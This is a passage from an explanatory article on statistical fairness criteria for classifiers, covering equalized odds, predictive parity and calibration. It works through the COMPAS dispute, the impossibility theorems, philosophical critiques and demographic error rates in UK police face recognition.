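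"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tested its method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive group. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt over the next 18 to 24 months. A hypothetical lender profited from a group of borrowers only if at least 82% of them did not default. With one threshold for everyone, the lender earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian applicants who would not have defaulted. The lender earned 92.8% of the maximum under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalized odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity because the lender could no longer take advantage of the score's greater accuracy for white applicants.

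### Objections to adjusting decisions by group

The most practical objection is legal, because the method applies different rules to different groups. In US hiring, Title VII bans separate thresholds by race or sex. It also bans altering test results by group in any other way, so randomly rejecting some members of group A would be no safer. An employer might argue that a résumé classifier is not a "test", but relying on that argument would be risky. A US lender could not use the method with race either, because the law prohibits using race in credit scoring.

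The lottery also treats people with the same score differently depending on their group. In the example, an applicant who scores 0.6 is certain of an interview in group B but has only a 20% chance in group A. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that members of one group cannot get the odds that the other group gets. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* proposes gathering more information about people before deciding, and reports that this works better than randomising.

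Equalized odds can also harm the group that the classifier serves better. If the employer previously used a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, it selected 450 of the 500 qualified applicants in group A. It now selects 300, while group B's results have not changed. This is known as levelling down. A different target could help group B, for example by lowering its threshold to 0.3, but the employer would then interview twice as many of group B's unqualified applicants.

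Hardt and colleagues reply that the method gives decision-makers a reason to improve their predictions. A lender that maximises profit may not bother to learn how to assess a small group, and creditworthy members of that group are refused loans as a result. Under equalized odds, poor predictions for any group reduce the lender's profit on every group. This argument is stronger for lending than for the hiring example, where much of the harm falls on the 150 qualified people in group A who lose interviews. Hardt and colleagues recommend the adjustment only when better data and inputs are no longer an option. Equal opportunity avoids the lottery.

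The legal restrictions apply to decisions, so a reviewer can still use equalized odds as a measurement. But a failed test does not reveal the cause. Hardt and colleagues show this with an example of two lenders. One lender's score combines an applicant's financial record with a stand-in for ethnicity, such as the languages spoken at home. The other's uses only income, which differs between ethnic groups and directly affects whether people repay. In the example, the two scores have exactly the same statistical relationship to group and repayment. Most people would judge the lenders differently, but no test based only on score, group and repayment could tell them apart, so a reviewer also has to examine the inputs to each score.

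### Face recognition

Comparing error rates is a natural way to test products that do harm mainly by failing for some people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. That study prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to examine group differences in face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In 2019 NIST found differences in most of the algorithms it tested.

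Unlike the programs in *Gender Shades*, face recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

For one-to-one comparisons, such as checking a traveller against a passport, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 pairs of different people match. NIST then compares this false-positive rate across age groups, sexes and regions of birth. False negatives and false positives tend to have different causes. Bad photography causes many false negatives, for instance when a camera underexposes dark skin or nobody adjusts it for a very tall person. False positives vary between groups even in good photographs, which can happen if the developer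 trained the algorithm on too few people from some groups.

Searching a database is harder, because the software has to give a low score to everyone in it who isn't a match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes tests on a database of about 350,000 people, grouped by sex and four regions of birth. The results it highlights include a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and one about 19 times as high for West African women. In the best of its examples, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

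NIST warns that these ratios partly reflect the size of each group in the database, since a larger group offers more chances of a false match. However, the database contained only about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which can explain only a small part of a 200-fold gap. It contained fewer West African women than Eastern European women, so group size can't explain the higher rate for West African women.

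NIST uses a single threshold for all groups because a face recognition system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph. The group-specific thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed are therefore rarely an option, even where the law would allow them. An operator can instead raise the threshold for everyone or use a better algorithm.

False positives do the most harm when the database is a list of suspects. In 2023 US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition in its shops. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that false positives were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Staff acting on false matches confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl.

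### The UK police database

British police use face recognition to look for unknown suspects among about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (December 2025) of an independent test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full test results for the software, which is made by Cognitec.

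The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 police photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches, and the true positive rate is the share of these that found the right person. The volunteer was not in the database for another 3,914 searches, and the false positive rate is the share of these that returned anybody scoring above the threshold.

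| Group searched for | True positive rate at 0.9 | True positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
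| All volunteers | 91.9% | 99.0% | 2.7% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software came close to equal opportunity, with true positive rates within one percentage point of each other, but its false positive rate was almost 100 times as high for Black women as for white women. At 0.9, there were no false positives for any group, but the true positive rate was 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. Reviewers who checked only true positive rates could therefore pass the software at 0.8, and those who checked only false positive rates could pass it at 0.9.

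A false positive harms the person in the database who is wrongly matched and may become a suspect, rather than the person in the search photograph. The laboratory therefore estimated who would be wrongly returned as the top match at a threshold of 0.7 if the people police searched for had the same demographic makeup as those they arrest. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests but 9% of the wrong top matches, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong matches. These shares are only illustrative because the test database, unlike the real one, had equal numbers from each group.

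Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. DESIblitz reports that the police lead for the database defended the reversal as the best way to "protect the public from those who could cause harm".

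The laboratory's results suggest a much smaller drawback to raising the threshold. Moving from 0.8 to 0.85 reduced the overall false positive rate from 2.7% to 0.2%, while the true positive rate fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly good, and police often search with stills from security cameras, which may well produce lower scores even for true matches. The police figures include all potential matches, right or wrong, so they do not show how many real suspects the higher threshold would have missed.

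The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use, but the Home Office says the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches at that threshold. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false positive rates are large.

The Home Office's main answer to the bias is human review. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every potential match, and officers must look for other evidence before acting on it. In November 2026 police inspectors found that this did not always happen. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, and some made too few further enquiries. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition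 error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how police held Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, for almost ten hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited, after the software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and produced no false positives at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on the algorithm's own scale, so it met equalized odds without any adjustment by group. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7,727, the true positive rate was 95.3% for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. At 2,010, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people in their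 twenties and 2.8% for those aged 42 or over. The laboratory used the same volunteers' photographs as in the Cognitec test and cautions that police may have to set a different threshold for images of different quality.

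## Equally reliable predictions, and why they conflict with equal error rates

Equalized odds compares people who share a label, such as all the qualified applicants. A manager who reads a hiring screen's results does not yet know who is qualified. She wants to know how many of the people it selects will turn out to be qualified, a share that statisticians call precision:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

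A classifier meets predictive parity if its precision is the same in every group. The hiring screen has a precision of 400 / 500 = 80% in group A and 240 / 380 = 63% in group B, so it fails predictive parity even though it meets equalized odds exactly. If the manager interviews everyone it selects, one in five of the group A candidates she meets will be unqualified, compared with more than one in three from group B. She may learn to expect less of group B's candidates, which would hurt the 240 qualified ones.

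The screen's rejections, however, are more reliable in group B. In group A, 100 of the 500 rejected applicants (20%) are qualified, compared with 60 of 620 (about 10%) in group B. This share is the false omission rate, and a reviewer can compare it across groups in the same way.

In fraud detection, precision is the share of investigations that find fraud. If precision is 60% in group A and 30% in group B, investigators investigate 67 innocent people for every 100 frauds they find in group A, and 233 for every 100 in group B.

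### Calibration within groups

Predictive parity concerns decisions made at one threshold, while calibration concerns the scores used to make them. A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, a fraction s of the people who score s turn out positive. For example, in both group A and group B, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 should be qualified.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a practical reason for wanting calibration within each group. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance in one group and a 50% chance in another, anyone using the score would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* points out that calibration is also relatively easy to get, because most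 standard training methods push scores towards it.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser definition. A given score must correspond to the same likelihood of the predicted outcome in every group, but the score itself need not equal that likelihood. This suits products that score people from 1 to 10, where a 7 is not a probability.

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a screen selects 300 people from each group, and all of them score either 0.6 or 0.9. In group A, 100 people score 0.6 and 200 score 0.9, so 60 + 180 = 240 are qualified and precision is 80%. In group B, 200 people score 0.6 and 100 score 0.9, so 120 + 90 = 210 are qualified and precision is 70%. Each score corresponds to the same chance of being qualified in both groups, but precision is lower in group B because more of its selected people score just above the threshold.

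Predictive parity doesn't guarantee calibration either. If 80% of the selected applicants in each group are qualified but the screen gives every selected applicant a score of 0.99, precision is equal across groups but the scores are too high.

A more serious weakness is that a score can be calibrated in each group and still ignore information that would help separate qualified from unqualified applicants within one group. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 applicants in group B hold a trade certificate, and that 240 of the holders and 60 of the other 600 applicants are qualified. A score based on the certificate would be 0.6 for holders and 0.1 for everyone else in the group. A score that ignores the certificate would be 0.3 for everyone in the group. Both scores are calibrated. At a threshold of 0.5, the employer would select all 400 holders using the first score, including 240 of the 300 qualified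 applicants, but would select nobody from group B using the second.

An employer who wanted to keep group B out could therefore assess group A carefully and group B crudely, and still pass a calibration test. A reviewer can catch this by also comparing true positive rates, since group B's would be zero.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between reliable predictions and equal error rates became widely known through COMPAS, Northpointe's program for scoring defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so a prediction of reoffending was a burden to the defendant. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted scores of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels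 medium or high, as positive predictions, meaning predictions that the person would reoffend.

| Result | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated higher risk (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
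| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

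Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argues that COMPAS met predictive parity, because a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for defendants of either race. ProPublica agreed that about 60% of people of either race in the higher-risk categories had reoffended, but objected to how the mistakes were distributed between the two groups.

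ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct. For Black defendants, ProPublica divided the 805 false positives by the 1,795 people who did not reoffend. In Northpointe's measure, the denominator is the 2,174 people whom COMPAS rated higher risk. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about ProPublica's figure, while a judge deciding how much weight to give a rating has reason to care about Northpointe's.

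Chouldechova analysed the same data and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and met predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or more, but had unequal error rates throughout. When ProPublica counted only the "high" scores, Black defendants who did not reoffend were still three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly rated high risk, so the disparity was not simply a result of ProPublica's original threshold, which some critics thought was too low.

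COMPAS did not do as well on predictive parity by sex. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women given the same rating. A judge who read the rating the same way for both would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

These figures are approximate. In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that it had matched about 4% to the wrong criminal records. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) reported an important mistake in the data on reoffending within two years. An arrest is also an imperfect sign of a crime, so the base rates may be biased. But better data would have settled the dispute only if it had shown equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

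### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed this with an equation that links the base rate (p), precision (PPV, for "positive predictive value"), the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). In a group of N people, N × p have a positive label, and the classifier finds a share TPR of them:

true positives = N × p × TPR

Precision fixes how many false positives come with them. At a precision of 80%, for example, there are 20 false positives for every 80 true positives. In general:

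false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the N × (1 − p) people with a negative label, so N cancels out:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If precision and the true positive rate are equal in two groups, the false positive rates can differ only through p / (1 − p), the odds that a member of the group is positive. In the hiring example these odds are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 in group A and 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 in group B. Suppose the employer wants a precision of 80% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups:

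group A: FPR = 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%

group B: FPR = 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6%

The screen would still select 240 qualified people from group B, but 60 unqualified ones instead of 140. Unqualified applicants from group A would be more than twice as likely to get an interview as those from group B. The impact ratio would also fall from 0.76 to 0.60, because the screen would select 300 people from group B while still selecting 500 from group A.

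The employer could instead equalize precision and the false positive rate. But keeping the false positive rate at 20% and precision at 80% would require a true positive rate of 187% in group B, which is impossible. Lowering the false positive rate to 8.6% in both groups would make equal precision possible, but the screen would then select 80% of qualified applicants from group B and only 34% of those from group A.

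A more accurate classifier has a smaller gap in false positive rates. If precision and the true positive rate were both 95%, the false positive rates would be 5.0% and 2.1%, a gap of about 3 percentage points instead of 11.

The identity is only a partial defence of COMPAS, because it made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable but did not determine the size or form of that imbalance. The odds of reoffending were 1.63 times as high among Black defendants as among white ones. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would therefore have been 1.63 times as high. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants. Northpointe could have equalized false positive rates and kept predictive parity, but only by correctly flagging a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white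 ones.

Chouldechova also shows how unequal error rates turn into unequal penalties. If courts give a short penalty to people below the threshold and a long one to people above it, then among people who do not reoffend:

average extra penalty = (long penalty − short penalty) × difference in false positive rates

Suppose a higher-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence. By ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 12 × 0.214 = 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not reoffend, even though the rating is about equally reliable for both groups.

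A classifier that makes no false positives can have both equally reliable predictions and equal error rates, even when base rates differ. Its false positive rate is 0% and its precision is 100% in every group, and its true positive rates can also be equal, even if it misses many people. The British police's face recognition software made no false positives at a threshold of 0.9, so equal true positive rates were mathematically possible, but the actual rates differed. Tools that predict behaviour, such as reoffending, rarely avoid all false positives.

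### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They consider three requirements:

- The score is calibrated within groups.
- People with positive labels have the same average score in every group.
- People with negative labels have the same average score in every group.

The requirements about average scores apply the idea of equalized odds to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three requirements only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every label perfectly.

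The proof is short. Let μ be a group's base rate, x the average score of its positives and y the average score of its negatives. Calibration means that if 100 people have a score of 0.7, their scores add up to 70 and 70 of them are positive. Adding up every score in this way shows that the group's average score equals its base rate. That average is also a weighted average of x and y, so

μx + (1 − μ)y = μ

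Moving the terms in x to the other side and dividing by 1 − μ gives

y = μ / (1 − μ) × (1 − x)

The other two requirements make x and y the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so do the odds μ / (1 − μ), and the equation can hold in both groups only if 1 − x is zero, which means x = 1 and y = 0. Since scores cannot go above 1 or below 0, every positive must have a score of exactly 1 and every negative exactly 0.

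With the base rates from the hiring example, the equations are y = 1 − x for group A and y = 0.43 × (1 − x) for group B. Both equations hold only when x = 1 and y = 0.

The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced. It also applies to a judge who estimates risk from experience, so replacing software with people would not remove the conflict. If base rates are equal, a score can meet all three requirements, but it is not guaranteed to. Giving everyone the shared base rate as their score would meet them, but that score would be useless for choosing between people.

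### A calibrated score can still give equal error rates

The theorem applies all three requirements to the score. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, instead require calibration of the score and equal error rates only for the decisions based on it. Both can hold even when base rates differ, as the hiring screen shows. Suppose it gives these scores:

| Decision | Score in group A | Score in group B |
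|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Rejected | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Each score is the share of those applicants who are qualified, so the scores are calibrated, apart from rounding. A single threshold of 0.5 produces exactly the decisions in the original table, which meet equalized odds. The theorem still holds, because the average score of qualified applicants is 0.68 in group A and 0.52 in group B. The decisions don't reflect that difference, because applicants with scores of 0.63 and 0.80 both get interviews.

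Reich and Vijaykumar work out when this is possible. In every group, precision must be at least as high as the threshold, and the share of rejected people whose label is negative must be more than 1 minus the threshold. The hiring screen meets both conditions at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.7, precision in group B is too low, at 63%, so no calibrated score could lead to these decisions.

In a test on COMPAS, their method removed the differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. They also applied it to lending to applicants from different educational backgrounds. It increased both the lender's profit and the chance that creditworthy people got loans, compared with leaving out the sensitive inputs.

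The method has drawbacks, however. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* notes that a real classifier will rarely have the same error rates in two groups without adjustment, and that equalizing them means making predictions worse for the group with the lower error rates, which calibration does not prevent. The method also uses group membership to compute the score, so applying a single threshold to everyone would not necessarily make it lawful in US hiring or lending. Precision, the measure Northpointe relied on, would still differ between the groups.

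### Which criteria can hold together

Other combinations of criteria are possible too. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) checked every combination of seven criteria for yes-or-no classifiers: demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equal false omission rates, predictive parity, equal accuracy, and treatment equality, which requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in every group.

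They count a combination as possible if it can hold for a range of unequal base rates without fixing any cell of the confusion matrix at a single value. All 21 pairs are possible, but only five of the 35 sets of three are, and no set of four is. The table shows each of the five sets applied to the hiring example, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

| Criteria that hold together | An example that meets them | What still differs (A, B) |
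|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates | A lottery that selects 40% of everyone | Precision: 50%, 30% |
| Equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, equal accuracy | The original screen | Precision: 80%, 63% |
| Equal true positive rates, predictive parity, treatment equality | True positive rate and precision both 80% | False positive rate: 20%, 8.6% |
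| Equal false positive rates, equal false omission rates, treatment equality | False positive rate 20%, false omission rate 10% | True positive rate: 91%, 79% |
| Predictive parity, equal false omission rates, equal accuracy | Precision 80%, false omission rate 20% | True positive rate: 80%, 44% |

The lottery shows how weak this definition of "possible" is. Demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the classifier's decisions are unrelated to who is qualified. Defrance and De Bie acknowledge this and note that other researchers therefore call the two criteria incompatible.

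The last row of the table shows a calibrated yes-or-no classifier. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) shows that for such a classifier, calibration within groups means that precision has one fixed value in every group and the false omission rate has another. In the example, this puts qualified applicants from group B at a serious disadvantage, because the screen finds only 44% of them.

Two fairness criteria that can be satisfied together can still rule out accurate decisions. Demographic parity and predictive parity together require the screen to select the same number of qualified people from each group of 1,000. Group B has only 300 qualified applicants, so the screen must reject at least 200 of the 500 in group A, even if it identifies every qualified applicant correctly.

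### How unequal base rates separate selection rates

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, examine how demographic parity and equalized odds diverge. If a classifier meets equalized odds, then

difference in selection rates = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

For the hiring screen, this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the gap of 12 percentage points between its selection rates. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, as in a lottery. A more accurate classifier has a larger gap, which reaches 20 points, the difference in base rates, if it makes no mistakes.

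The table keeps the true positive rate at 80% and the false positive rate at 20%, and varies only the base rate. The impact ratio compares each group with one whose base rate is 50%.

| Base rate | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 80% |
| 40% | 44% | 0.88 | 73% |
| 30% | 38% | 0.76 | 63% |
| 20% | 32% | 0.64 | 50% |
| 10% | 26% | 0.52 | 31% |

With these error rates, the screen fails the four-fifths rule once the second group's base rate falls below one in three.

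Bargh and colleagues illustrate the reverse problem with an invented bank that shortlists mortgage applicants. Among the applicants, 33% of experienced workers would repay on time, compared with 10% of young workers. The bank shortlists 30% of each group and 70% of those in each group who would repay, so it meets both demographic parity and equal opportunity. But it also shortlists 26% of the young workers who would not repay, compared with 10% of the experienced ones. On these figures, precision is 78% for experienced workers and 23% for young workers.

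Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, are concerned about reviews that check only selection rates. They say an assessment framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends this check for risk profiling but does not explicitly mention error rates. They advise reviewers to find out whether base rates differ, estimating them if necessary, before drawing conclusions from selection rates.

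### How close a classifier can come

These results concern exact equality, which reviewers seldom demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the product. They calculated which combinations of error rates such margins allow, then looked for classifiers that achieved them on five real datasets. With a small margin, they found many classifiers whose false positive rates, false negative rates and precision were nearly equal across groups, even when base rates differed moderately. These classifiers were often easier to find when only a few people could be selected, as with a limited number of interviews.

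How much the margin helps depends on the base rates. Suppose the screen keeps its original results for group A, with precision and a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. If the employer allows a margin of five points on each measure, precision in group B can be as low as 75% and the true positive rate as high as 85%. By Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rate in group B is then at most 12%, which is still eight points below group A's. The screen could meet all three limits with a margin of seven points, or with five points if group B's base rate were 40% instead of 30%.

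A more accurate screen could meet the five-point margin at the original base rates:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 400 of 500 | 252 of 300 |
| Unqualified people selected | 60 of 500 | 54 of 700 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 7.7% |
| Precision | 87% | 82% |

This is consistent with another theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, under which a score can come close to meeting their three requirements only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The theorem doesn't rule out useful compromises at margins of several points. But the calculation shows only that such results are arithmetically possible. An employer may not have good enough information about applicants to build this screen, so the experiments by Bell and colleagues on real data matter more than their count of possible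 combinations.

A margin in percentage points can also be too wide when the rates are low. At a threshold of 0.8, the British police software's false positive rates for Asian and white women would fall within a five-point margin, although the rate for Asian women was about 30 times the rate for white women.

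## Which criterion a review should require

A product can rarely meet every criterion when base rates differ, so a reviewer has to decide which gaps matter. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians disagree about whether fairness requires any of the criteria.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness requires at most one of the statistical criteria. He imagines giving people weighted coins at random, each labeled with its exact chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigning the people to one of two rooms. A program uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts that they will toss heads if the score is above 0.5.

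In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 0.6 chance and 10 have coins with a 0.4 chance. If the coins land heads at exactly these rates, 10 people in each room toss heads, so the base rates are equal.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
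| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The argument has three premises:

1. If a fair predictor can break a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
2. The coin program is fair.
3. The coin program breaks every common criterion except calibration within groups.

Hedden tests a program he considers fair against eleven fairness criteria and finds that it violates ten. He concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness. The impossibility theorems cannot explain this result, because they apply only when base rates differ between groups, and in his example the base rates are equal.

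The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the two rooms having very different mixtures of coins. If thousands of people went into each room at random, the mixtures would be almost the same and the gaps would nearly disappear. This does not refute Hedden, who needs only one counterexample. But it means a large gap between two large social groups probably has a cause, even if that cause lies outside the classifier.

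Critics also question whether the coin program is a good model of a fair classifier. One objection is that a prediction can't be unfair if nobody acts on it. Hedden replies that the organisers could pay people according to the predictions and still treat nobody differently because of their room. Another objection is that rooms are not like races or sexes. Hedden agrees that nobody has oppressed people for being in room A, and that a person's room has no influence on the coin. He says he left these complications out deliberately, to have a case that is clearly fair.

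Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the counterexample but deny that it applies to most real classifiers. A coin's label describes only that coin, but a classifier such as COMPAS judges a defendant by what other people did. They compare a car insurer that sets a driver's premium from her own record with one that sets it from the accidents of people like her. They argue that judging people by others' behaviour is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. Better predictions might outweigh it, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, in which case a criterion such as equalized odds could be necessary.

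In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher replies by changing the example so that the coins come from factory batches and each label records how other coins from the same batch landed. The predictions then rest on data about other coins, but the program still seems fair. Viganò and colleagues could answer that only people, not coins, have a claim to be judged as individuals. But they show only that some criterion might be necessary. They do not say which one, or why equal error rates would make up for judging someone by other people's conduct.

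Hedden's example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it does not prove that calibration is necessary either. Fleisher imagines a city that checks homes for lead paint, which is more common in the homes of Black owners. Missing a home could poison a child and treating one is cheap, so the city gives every home the maximum score and treats them all. Black owners' homes are then more likely to contain lead than white owners' homes with the same score, yet nobody has a reasonable complaint. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that people do not usually think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it is uncalibrated.

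Calibration also depends on which groups a reviewer compares: COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex.

### A gap as evidence

Hedden accepts that breaking a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, even if breaking it is not unfair in itself. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) uses this idea to defend comparing error rates. She argues that precision and calibration concern what to believe about someone with a given score, while fairness is mainly about how to treat that person.

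Deciding how to treat people involves deciding which mistakes are worse. Airport security searches many harmless travellers to avoid missing a terrorist, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate (the share of actual positives that a classifier misses). On ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the ratio is 45 / 28 = 1.6 for Black defendants and 23 / 48 = 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if wrongly flagging someone counted as the less serious mistake for Black defendants and the more serious one for white defendants.

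Hellman warns that this appearance can mislead. If police arrest 100 people at random, a court that applies its usual standard of proof will release far more of them than if the police had arrested 100 strong suspects. The ratio of its mistakes will also change, even though its standard has not. An unequal ratio is therefore a reason to investigate.

She suggests investigating two possibilities. The labels may be biased, for example because police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct. Or the labels may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice that the decision would make worse. If victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them makes them suffer for it again.

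Fleisher extends this approach to all the criteria. A suspect's fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt, although a guilty person could have worn gloves and an innocent one could have handled the weapon earlier. Similarly, a reviewer should work out what results a fair product would give in its setting and treat departures from them as evidence of unfairness. For a credit score that borrowers use to judge whether they can afford a loan, Fleisher would expect calibration and, if base rates differ, unequal false positive rates, so those unequal rates would not be evidence of unfairness. For COMPAS, he considers the unequal false positive rates stronger evidence than the calibration, because the people wrongly flagged may go to jail.

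This approach avoids the counterexamples, but it gives reviewers a lot of discretion. Someone who wants to approve a product can usually think of an innocent explanation for a gap. Reviewers can guard against this by writing down what they expect, and why, before they see the results.

### One standard for people at the same risk

Differences in error rates between groups can often be explained without discrimination. As *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains, error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so they can differ even when a classifier applies the same standard to everyone.

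Suppose a benefits agency can investigate a claim for £300, and stopping a fraud saves it £1,000. An investigation is then worthwhile if the risk of fraud is at least 300 / 1,000 = 30%. In each group of 1,000 claimants, some have a 40% risk and the rest 10%. The agency knows these risks exactly and investigates everyone above 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants with a 40% risk (investigated) | 100 | 300 |
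| Claimants with a 10% risk (not investigated) | 900 | 700 |
| Frauds found | 40 | 120 |
| Frauds missed | 90 | 70 |
| Honest claimants investigated | 60 | 180 |
| Honest claimants left alone | 810 | 630 |
| False positive rate | 6.9% | 22.2% |
| True positive rate | 31% | 63% |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |

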